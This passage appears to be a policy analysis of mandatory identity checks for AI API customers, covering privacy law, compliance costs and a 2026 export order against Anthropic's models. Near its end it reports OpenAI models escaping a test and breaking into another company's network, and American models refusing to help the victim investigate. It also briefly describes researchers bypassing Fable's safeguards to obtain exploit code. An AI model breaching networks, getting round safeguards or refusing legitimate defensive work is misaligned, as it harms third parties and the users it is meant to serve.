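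In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with the consumer version of Claude, partly because Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose them to regulators. Mondaq's *SDNY Addresses Privilege And Work Product Implications* notes that he left open whether business products with stronger confidentiality terms, which many API customers use, might be different. Although the ruling concerned privilege, the government might make a similar argument if a KYC law required providers to warn customers that they might be reported. It could cite the warning as proof that nobody expected privacy. *Chatrie* makes that argument harder, because the majority did not treat accepting a service's terms as giving up the Fourth Amendment.

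### Private companies doing police work

Cato notes that the bank-reporting statute lets the Treasury designate a financial institution as an "agent of the United States Government", and fears that broad KYC rules would make AI labs government agents without saying so. The legal form of this objection rests on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government and not private companies. But a company that searches on the government's behalf can count as the government. So if a law made providers search their customers' prompts and report what they found, police would get information without a warrant that they would otherwise need one to obtain.

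This is a problem only if the Constitution protects the information. Banks must monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions, and the objection hasn't ended those requirements, largely because *Miller* leaves bank records unprotected. If courts extend *Chatrie* to prompts, a duty to monitor them will be much harder to defend than a duty to monitor payments.

Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to look for them. Courts have mostly held that companies that scan voluntarily are not acting for the government. A law on model APIs could follow the same pattern by requiring providers to report only what they had already noticed. A duty like the one in the adapted rule discussed earlier, which requires the cloud provider to notice the false café, is riskier. It would be safer if it required the provider to monitor only the number of requests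 each customer makes, not their content.

Even a duty to preserve records can raise privacy concerns. The ACLU objects to investigators requiring an email provider to copy a user's account while they decide whether to seek a warrant, which took nine months in one case. It considers the copying itself a seizure. A rule requiring AI providers to store every customer's prompts would invite the same objection on a larger scale, whereas a rule about names and registration numbers would involve records more like those in *Shultz*.

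### The Stored Communications Act

A reporting duty would meet a federal statute before it met the Constitution. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications and computing services may tell the government about their customers. In general, an agency needs:

- a subpoena for basic details such as a name, address and means of payment
- possibly a court order for records of the network addresses a customer used, in CDT's view
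- a warrant for the content of communications, which Pfefferkorn argues includes prompts and a model's answers.

*The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) explained why the cloud rule's training reports appeared to break the Stored Communications Act. The Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which is nearly the same as Commerce's definition of a cloud provider. These companies can't give the government customer information without legal process, the customer's consent or a narrow exception, such as an imminent danger to life. A regulation or executive order cannot override a statute, and Salgado and Litt argued that IEEPA, a general emergency law from the 1970s, does not override a more specific law that Congress passed later. Litt had been the chief lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, so the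 objection was not limited to people who distrust those agencies.

CDT agreed, but conceded that the duty to collect and keep records raised no legal problem under the Act. Commerce could therefore require cloud providers to verify customers, store the results and wait for a subpoena. Investigators would get much of what they want, but only after they had a reason to ask about someone.

The Act's coverage of model APIs is less certain than Pfefferkorn suggests. She points out that the Homeland Security agent who sought the OpenAI warrant cited the Act, but admits that he may have copied the wording from a standard form. Even if the Act applies, Congress can create an exception for compulsory reports on prompts. Customers would then be protected only by the Fourth Amendment, which no court appears to have applied to such reports.

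### Checking fewer people

Cato considers KYC sensible in one case, when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. The same reasoning could support a legal duty limited to the most capable or least restricted models. Ordinary customers could stay anonymous, and a court would have less reason to find the law too broad. But, like the proposals for verified access, such a law would do little about distillation.

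Requiring checks only for the largest users would also exempt most people. A threshold of 10,000 requests a month would cover the Lisbon company but few hobbyists. However, it would have missed most of the accounts that Anthropic described, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each in total.

Checking only organisations would avoid the hardest privacy questions. The Lisbon company's name and registration number are already public, and the Court in *Shultz* repeated that corporations can't claim the same right to privacy as individuals. But beneficial owners are people, and their home addresses and dates of birth are not usually public. Congress would also have to decide how to treat individuals who want their own API accounts. If it exempted them, a proxy service could register its accounts in individuals' names. If it excluded them, students and freelance researchers would have to find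 an organisation to vouch for them.

The law could exempt providers with effective controls against abuse, as the cloud rule proposed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study of how providers might qualify, including as a consortium. An exemption would spare customers from handing over passports, but a provider that doesn't know who its customers are has to monitor what they do more closely, which could be a greater loss of privacy for someone asking a sensitive question.

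## What would mandatory checks cost developers and their customers?

Checking a customer takes staff time, and some customers would rather leave than be checked. The best starting point for estimating the cost is the cloud rule proposed in January 2024, which the Bureau of Industry and Security expected to cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies sold the services it wanted to regulate.

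### The official estimate

The low figure is based on the rule covering 25 cloud providers and no resellers. The high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the bureau thought most of them did not resell cloud services. Each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. An operations manager, who costs $118 an hour including overheads, would spend about 20 minutes on each account, so each check would cost $39.

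Much of the remaining cost would not depend on the number of customers. A company would spend 80 hours writing its identification program, then pay managers and lawyers to update it at least once a year and certify it to the government. In the low estimate, updating the programs would cost more ($97,440) than checking the customers ($77,880).

The estimate counts only the staff time of American companies. It leaves out new software, fees paid to identity-checking firms, lost sales and the time customers spend on the checks. The bureau also said it lacked the data to put a precise dollar value on the rule's benefits, so it could not compare them with the costs.

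### What the industry said

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the rule (Friedman, 2024, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). Trade associations said the official estimate was far too low.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a better-fitting census category, which includes web hosting and data processing, contains more than 17,000 firms. It also passed on one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and $1 million or more to set up a program. Most sign-up systems are built to take payments, and companies would have to redesign them to examine passports and compare them with live photographs. The member's estimate was anonymous and came without a calculation, but the $9,440 the bureau allowed for developing a program includes no engineering.

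The coalition also cited a 2022 survey in which global banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. No bank takes a month to open an ordinary current account, so these figures probably come from reviews of large corporate clients with complicated ownership. They are a poor estimate of the cost of checking a six-person software company.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that mandatory checks would cost the American cloud infrastructure industry $2.5 billion a year (SIIA, 2024). It estimated that American banks spent about 5.2 per cent of their revenue on know-your-customer compliance in 2019, and applied that share to the cloud industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. The estimate depends on costs rising with revenue, but the cost of identity checks depends mostly on the number of customers, so a cloud company that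 doubled its sales to the same customers would not have to check them again.

| Source | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, low | 25 firms, 100 new accounts each | $270,672 a year |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, high | 1,837 firms, 1,000 new accounts each | $171.7 million a year |
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition, member's estimate | Setting up a program at a smaller company | $1 million or more |
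| Internet Infrastructure Coalition, citing a bank survey | Reviewing one bank customer | $500 to $4,500 |
| SIIA | All American cloud infrastructure providers | $2.5 billion a year |

### From cloud companies to model developers

A law on frontier models would cover far fewer companies than the cloud rule, but each might have many more customers than the bureau assumed. The bureau's high estimate is 1,000 new accounts per company per year, while the February distillation campaigns alone used about 24,000 accounts.

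If 100,000 customers opened accounts with a developer in a year, checking them all at $39 each would cost $3.9 million, or about 0.4% of a $1 billion annual AI budget. At the banks' prices it would cost $50 million to $450 million. The $39 figure is closer for most API customers because software can do much of the work, but 20 minutes may not be enough to check the Lisbon company and its three owners.

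Lost sales could easily cost more than the checks. If the same developer earned $1 billion a year from foreign customers, and customers accounting for 1 per cent of that revenue left, it would lose $10 million a year.

Small customers might find it harder to get access. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) predicted that the expense of identity checks would end many free services that protect small businesses and civil society groups from cyberattacks. Similarly, checking a student who spends $15 a year on a model API would cost the developer more than she pays. The developer could absorb the loss, charge a minimum fee or turn her away.

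Customers would also have to keep their details up to date. Under the cloud rule, if one of the Lisbon founders sold her 25 per cent stake, the company would have to tell its provider. This would be a minor chore for a small firm, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition expects more resistance from larger companies, which often treat the names of their investors as confidential.

### Would the checks favour large companies?

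The Cato Institute warns that know-your-customer rules for AI could create a "moat" for incumbents. It argues that compliance is a heavier burden for start-ups, and that underfunded agencies may pursue start-ups first because foreign offenders are harder to reach.

The official figures suggest that compliance costs more per customer for smaller providers. The bureau's low estimates of a provider's fixed costs total about $8,100 a year, excluding the work on foreign resellers and AI training reports. On those estimates, a provider with 100 new customers a year would pay about $120 to check each one. The cost falls to about $47 with 1,000 new customers and just over $39 with a million. A $1 million setup cost would add $1,000 per customer for a provider with 1,000 customers.

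The bureau nevertheless refused to exempt small firms, because hackers could use any provider to attack a wider network. That reasoning is sound for rented servers, but it would apply to a model API only if a small provider offered a model capable of serious harm.

The argument that mandatory checks would protect large companies from smaller competitors is weaker for frontier developers, because companies that can afford to train these models are already large. A start-up training a small model would fall below the thresholds in most of the general AI bills. The smaller companies at risk are those that sell access to other companies' models, such as routing services, if the law covers whoever opens the customer's account.

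Large companies also objected to the cloud rule. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reported that Microsoft wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". A year earlier, its president had proposed know-your-customer duties for AI. The argument about incumbents could still hold, since a company can object to a cost that hurts its smaller competitors more.

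### Would foreign customers leave?

Several commenters predicted that the Commerce Department's proposed rule would drive customers away from US cloud providers. Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, quoted Amazon's warning that customers might move to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own. NetChoice (2024), a trade group for internet companies, also expected customers to move to foreign providers.

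The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) said the likely winners were Huawei and Alibaba, which it called the largest cloud infrastructure providers after the American ones. It expected them to gain most in emerging markets, where customers worry less about foreign companies collecting their data. But customers with few such worries probably wouldn't object much to an American identity check either. Price and convenience would matter more to them. The council did not estimate how many customers would move.

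Some commenters worried more about trust. CCIA (2024) said in a joint letter with other trade associations that reports on AI training would undermine trust in American cloud providers. The Consumer Technology Association (2024) thought foreign AI companies might see the reports as forced sharing of trade secrets and take their business elsewhere. Both concerns are about what the government would learn about a customer's work, and a check that recorded only the Lisbon company's name, address and owners would reveal no trade secrets.

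Switching models may take a customer only a few lines of code, while moving its databases and software to another cloud can take months. CNAS describes routing services that already send each request to whichever model offers the best price or performance. It also notes that the big American clouds sell access to downloadable models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. If a law covered only closed frontier models, the Lisbon company could switch to a Chinese model without changing its cloud provider.

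Many models can read receipts, so the Lisbon company has little reason to put up with an intrusive check, but a customer with a harder task has fewer alternatives. In June 2026, CNAS found that Chinese models came closer to American ones on science and engineering tests than on tests of abstract reasoning.

The Cato Institute offers no usage data for its prediction that security researchers would switch to foreign or downloadable models. Writing to Commerce about the cloud rule in 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mention that cybercriminals had used Meta's downloadable Llama 2 model. This shows that such models are useful to some criminals, but not that identity checks led them to switch. OpenAI's existing checks on organisations would be a better test, because the company can see how many customers begin verification and give up.

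### Does an American duty need allies?

Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the cloud rule's identity checks but pointed out that hackers could rent servers from a foreign provider. They wanted Commerce to proceed with the checks while persuading allies to adopt similar ones. But they wanted the allies to act first on AI training reports. Otherwise, they argued, foreign developers would avoid American clouds, and allied governments would object to Washington collecting information on their companies' models.

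The claim that mandatory checks are futile unless allies also adopt them is fairly strong for rented servers, because a hacker can use one almost anywhere. It is weaker for distillation. A company that wants to copy Claude needs Claude's answers, and the three large clouds that CNAS describes as serving American models are all American. Congress could require checks by those clouds and the developers without waiting for Europe, though it would still need to deal with foreign subsidiaries and resellers. A customer who wants help writing malicious software may settle for any capable model, including one on his own computer. Allied laws would close off some of his options but not remove a model he had already downloaded.

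Allies might also retaliate. The Consumer Technology Association warned that the rule could encourage other governments to demand sensitive information from American companies. The US-China Business Council expected the rule to strengthen calls for "digital sovereignty", meaning national control over data and computing. The council cited a Mexican law that requires electronic payment companies to keep access to cloud providers from more than one legal jurisdiction.

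SIIA feared that the new reports to the US government would cast doubt on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, the agreement that lets companies move Europeans' personal data to the United States. European judges had already struck down its predecessor. Losing the agreement would affect many companies that have nothing to do with AI. The risk comes mainly from government access to data, so a law that required verification but left the records with the provider would be safer.

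### What developers could gain

Distillation, which lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities, gives developers a commercial reason to want checks. CNAS puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection that it will exceed $1 billion by 2027. A competitor that uses distillation avoids part of that expense and saves scarce computing power for other work.

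CNAS reasons that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep copying models if it weren't worthwhile. That is a sensible inference, but a developer can't use it to work out how much copying costs. If a developer lost $100 million a year in sales to copied models and spent $3.9 million on checks, the checks would have to recover about 4 per cent of the lost sales to cover their cost, not counting any customers they drove away.

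A developer in that position might check its customers without a law, as some do, but it can't protect itself alone. Copiers can go to a competitor that checks less, and a model trained on that competitor's answers can also compete with the first developer's product.

A common duty to check customers would close that route among American developers and cloud providers. Careful developers may like that it binds their competitors too, but it would raise costs for smaller sellers that do not yet check anyone, which worries people who fear the rules would shield large developers from competition. Foreign providers could still compete with fewer checks.

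### Thresholds and exemptions

A spending threshold would cut the cost. If 5,000 of the developer's 100,000 new customers spent more than $1,000 a year, checking only them would cost $195,000 instead of $3.9 million. The student and most hobbyists would be exempt.

However, the threshold would miss much of the copying. The token estimate that CNAS cites implies that, at $10 per million tokens, the February campaigns would have cost about $63 to $167 per fraudulent account. A $50 threshold would cover the average fraudulent account, but also many small businesses. If checks were required only for the most capable models, the Lisbon company could avoid them only by switching to a less capable one.

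Lawmakers could also reduce the cost by saying how much checking is enough. If a violation of the cloud rule cost a provider $250,000, skipping a $39 check would save money only if the chance of the penalty was below about 1 in 6,400. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for "safe harbors", which would protect providers that took specified steps.

The rule's exemption for companies that police abuse might not save them much. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought qualifying would probably be more burdensome than checking identities. CCIA complained that the draft set no deadline for a decision and provided no appeal if Commerce revoked an exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology saw more promise in the exemption, but wanted Commerce to define the minimum requirements, give companies time to meet them and follow a fair process before withdrawing an exemption. A small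 company is unlikely to spend $1 million on an abuse program if it could lose the exemption the following month.

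## Could the duty be enforced?

A duty to verify customers would work only if providers could establish their customers' real identities, regulators could tell whether providers had tried, and penalties could reach whoever broke the rules. The closest test came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

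### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this minor because every other model it tested could write the same code. The government disagreed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Rozenshtein, recounts the version given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the administration had asked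 Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without an export licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

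Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It later wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company was keeping Fable customers' data, including their prompts, for 30 days to help it investigate misuse, but prompts don't show a person's citizenship.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

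Export law can cover foreigners inside the United States through "deemed exports". If an American company releases controlled technology to a Portuguese engineer in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to Portugal. But BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. An API customer sees only the model's answers.

Commerce could reply that a customer who collects enough answers can distil the model, so access amounts to release. The Harvard essay counters that skilled people can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that an answer containing information needed to develop a controlled cyber weapon might itself count as technology. This could justify blocking some answers, but it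 is a weak reason to bar all foreigners from using the model.

Another possible route was for Commerce to put the models on its list of controlled items. The only listing that would have fitted was the abandoned Biden-era control on model weights, which the November rule on remote access to chips formally removed, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The Berman Amendment limits the emergency powers behind the 2024 cloud proposal by preventing the president from using them to restrict "informational materials". The Harvard essay describes a model's answers as arguably informational, so a company could challenge identity checks on an API on that ground if Commerce imposed them under those powers.

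A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

### How access returned

On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic House members asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his evidence and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technology. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications do, according to S&P Global (2026).

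Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos again to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*.

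Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then, the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and tell it about any malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither side announced a nationality check. The government had obtained a promise to report malicious activity, which is roughly the third of the banking duties, without requiring identity checks.

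Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August with nine questions and requested answers within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards the government would use to restrict a model, how a company could appeal, and whether officials would again use export law against foreigners living in the United States. They also warned that customers might choose Chinese models if they could not predict whether an American one would stay available, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute.

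### What more time would have changed

The episode shows that one AI company couldn't sort its customers in an evening. Opponents of identity checks could cite it as proof that AI companies can't do so at all, but a planned duty would give providers notice. The 2024 cloud proposal would have allowed a year, and the November chip rule gives companies that already provide the restricted access 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day.

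Identity records for every customer would still not have let Anthropic comply fully with the order. Anthropic had chosen its Mythos partners individually and knew who they were, yet it switched Mythos off too. This was probably because the partners employed foreigners, and a company's name and owners don't reveal the nationality of each person using the model. The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by approving organisations together with their foreign staff.

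If Anthropic had verified all its API customers before June, it could have cut off the Lisbon bookkeeping company and kept serving Americans who had shown a passport. But an American bookkeeping firm with a Portuguese employee would have had to block her access to the model on its own, and Anthropic would have had to rely on the firm's assurance that it had done so. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that such firms might have to search their internal tools and automated agents for anything that passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

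The lesson for lawmakers is to regulate account holders without regard to nationality where they can. The 2024 proposal partly does this by treating anyone located in the United States as a US person. The episode provides no evidence of how many impostors an identity check would catch, because Anthropic never ran one.

### Who is behind the account?

An identity check can confirm that a person or company exists, but it is worse at confirming that the applicant is that person or that the company isn't acting for someone else. The Cato Institute predicts that know-your-customer rules for AI would "filter for candor, more so than criminality", because honest firms would tell the truth and criminals would lie.

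Whether that matters depends on how many accounts the impostor needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a check catches 90 per cent of false applications. Someone who wants 24,000 accounts, the number in the copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, would need to submit about 240,000 applications, and a provider would be likely to notice the 216,000 refusals. Someone who wants a single account would need about ten attempts. At that rate, the check would be a serious obstacle to someone copying a model but only a nuisance to someone planning an attack.

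It is harder to find out who is behind a company than to identify an individual, and the US government recently gave up a tool that would have helped. Since 2018, banks have had to ask many business customers who their beneficial owners are, but for years they had no federal register to check the answers against. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file. The requirement took effect in January 2024, and courts soon suspended and revived it in response to lawsuits.

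In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners to FinCEN. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report. A laboratory in Shenzhen can therefore set up a Delaware company without telling FinCEN who owns it. An AI provider can ask the company who its owners are, as the 2024 cloud proposal would have required, but it has no federal record to check the answer against.

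The original register alone would not have solved this. The Act opened it mainly to law enforcement and, with the customer's consent, to financial institutions, so Congress would have had to give AI companies access too. Some owners would also have lied on the form, but a false filing would have been a federal offence that investigators could pursue. The reporting duty on millions of small firms lasted about 15 months before the retreat, which suggests that such duties are politically vulnerable. A duty on AI providers would fall on far fewer companies, though their small customers would have to supply the paperwork.

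Intermediaries add to the problem, because a provider that checks only its direct customers learns nothing about the people behind them.

### Could a regulator tell whether a provider had tried?

A regulator can judge a provider by its procedures, but not by whether any impostor got in, because some always will. The "reasonable belief" standard for banks, which the 2024 cloud proposal copied, suits this approach. An inspector can read the written program and check a sample of customer files to see whether staff followed it. The inspector could also submit test applications with false details. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so these inspections should be manageable, though cloud companies and resellers would add many more companies to inspect.

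Serious compliance failures can last for years even in banking, where regulators have decades of practice and keep resident examiners at large institutions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its American anti-money-laundering program and agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. The Justice Department said the bank had left 92 per cent of its transactions, by number, outside automated monitoring for more than six years. Other banks presumably noticed the size of the penalty.

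BIS, which drafted the cloud proposal, would be the obvious regulator for model APIs, but it has less capacity for this work than the bank agencies. It asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found, according to S&P Global, that by July the bureau had added no one to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that assessing dangerous models is the job of another part of the Commerce Department.

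The bureau's announcement of the November chip rule said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. An agency that doesn't want a rule can enforce it very lightly. If a statute gave Commerce the power to require customer checks but included no deadline or budget, its effect would depend heavily on who ran the bureau.

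### What the banks' reports achieve

Cato argues that the Bank Secrecy Act has produced a great deal of paperwork and little enforcement. It cites figures from its researcher Nick Anthony for a single unspecified year, in which banks and other firms spent $59 billion on compliance and sent the government 28 million reports, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened 275 investigations. That is about $2,100 per report and more than 100,000 reports per investigation.

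These figures make the system look worse than it is. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, however innocent, and those reports make up most of the total. In fiscal year 2023, FinCEN received about 20.8 million of them and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. A law on model APIs would not need an equivalent of the cash report. The 275 investigations also cover only the IRS, not other agencies that use the data, such as the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration.

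Investigators use the reports far more than one would guess from the number 275. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72 per cent had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In 2025, IRS criminal investigators said that the main suspect had a related filing in about 87 per cent of the cases they had recommended for prosecution over three years.

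Those numbers need as much caution as Cato's, because they come from people who value the reports and don't pay for them. A related filing may have contributed nothing to the case, and with more than 20 million cash reports a year, many suspects would have one anyway. Neither set of figures shows how many crimes would have gone unpunished without the reports, which we would need to know to judge whether they are worth $59 billion.

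Congress has repeatedly suspected that banks file too many cash reports. Cato recounts that in 1994 Congress told the Treasury to cut the number by at least 30 per cent, in 2001 found that the volume was again hindering law enforcement, and in 2020 ordered a review of the $10,000 reporting threshold, which still applies. Cato expects AI companies, like banks, to report every borderline case, because they would be penalized for missing a dangerous customer but not for filing an unnecessary report.

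How much this would matter depends on how common the offenders are. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, and its monitoring catches 90 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. If 24,000 accounts belong to a firm copying the model, the developer will report 21,600 of them along with 9,760 honest customers, so about two reports in three will be right. If instead ten accounts belong to people who want help with a weapon, it will report nine of them and about 10,000 honest customers, so roughly one report in 1,100 will be right. A reporting duty aimed at distillation could therefore be useful at a level of accuracy that would give officials looking for bioterrorists too many false reports to handle.

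### Whom could the penalties reach?

American providers are easy to punish, and they respond quickly. In June, Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. That responsiveness is a reason to set penalties with care, because a company that faces prosecution for serving the wrong person, and can't tell who that is, will refuse people it has no reason to suspect. The banking approach punishes a bank for a poor identity-check program but tolerates the occasional impostor. Under that approach, a provider would have less reason to turn away the Lisbon founder because her documents are unfamiliar.

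Foreign resellers are mostly beyond the reach of American courts, but they depend on American suppliers, who can close their accounts. Customers who lie are the hardest to punish. Cato warns that the government may waste resources chasing foreigners in places "where a U.S. subpoena carries little weight". Sanctions on large foreign firms, as H.R. 8283 proposes, could partly solve this problem, but they would not deter a lone hacker with no American assets.

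### Models that need no account

An identity check on API customers wouldn't affect a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. A customer check would be weaker still, since it applies only to companies that keep their models on their own servers.

How much this undermines a duty depends on how far the best closed models are ahead of downloadable ones. In the June dispute, Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable, so checking Fable's customers would not have kept that help from anyone. But Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If that is right, checks on access to Mythos would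 deny attackers a capability they could not get from a downloadable model, at least until one caught up.

Strict rules could also speed up the switch to those models. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, describes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* how American controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, among other technologies, led buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop their own. He thinks loose controls also fail, because goods leak to adversaries when companies don't check their customers closely enough. But his examples involve sales that the government restricted, and a buyer who only has to prove his identity has much less reason to leave.

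The senators' evidence that customers are already moving is thin. They wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June order, but that reflects investors' hopes rather than sales. Their other example is more relevant to identity checks. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network, and the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the American ones kept refusing to help. The American models' safeguards treated a company under attack much like an attacker. A developer that had already verified the company as a defender could have relaxed them.
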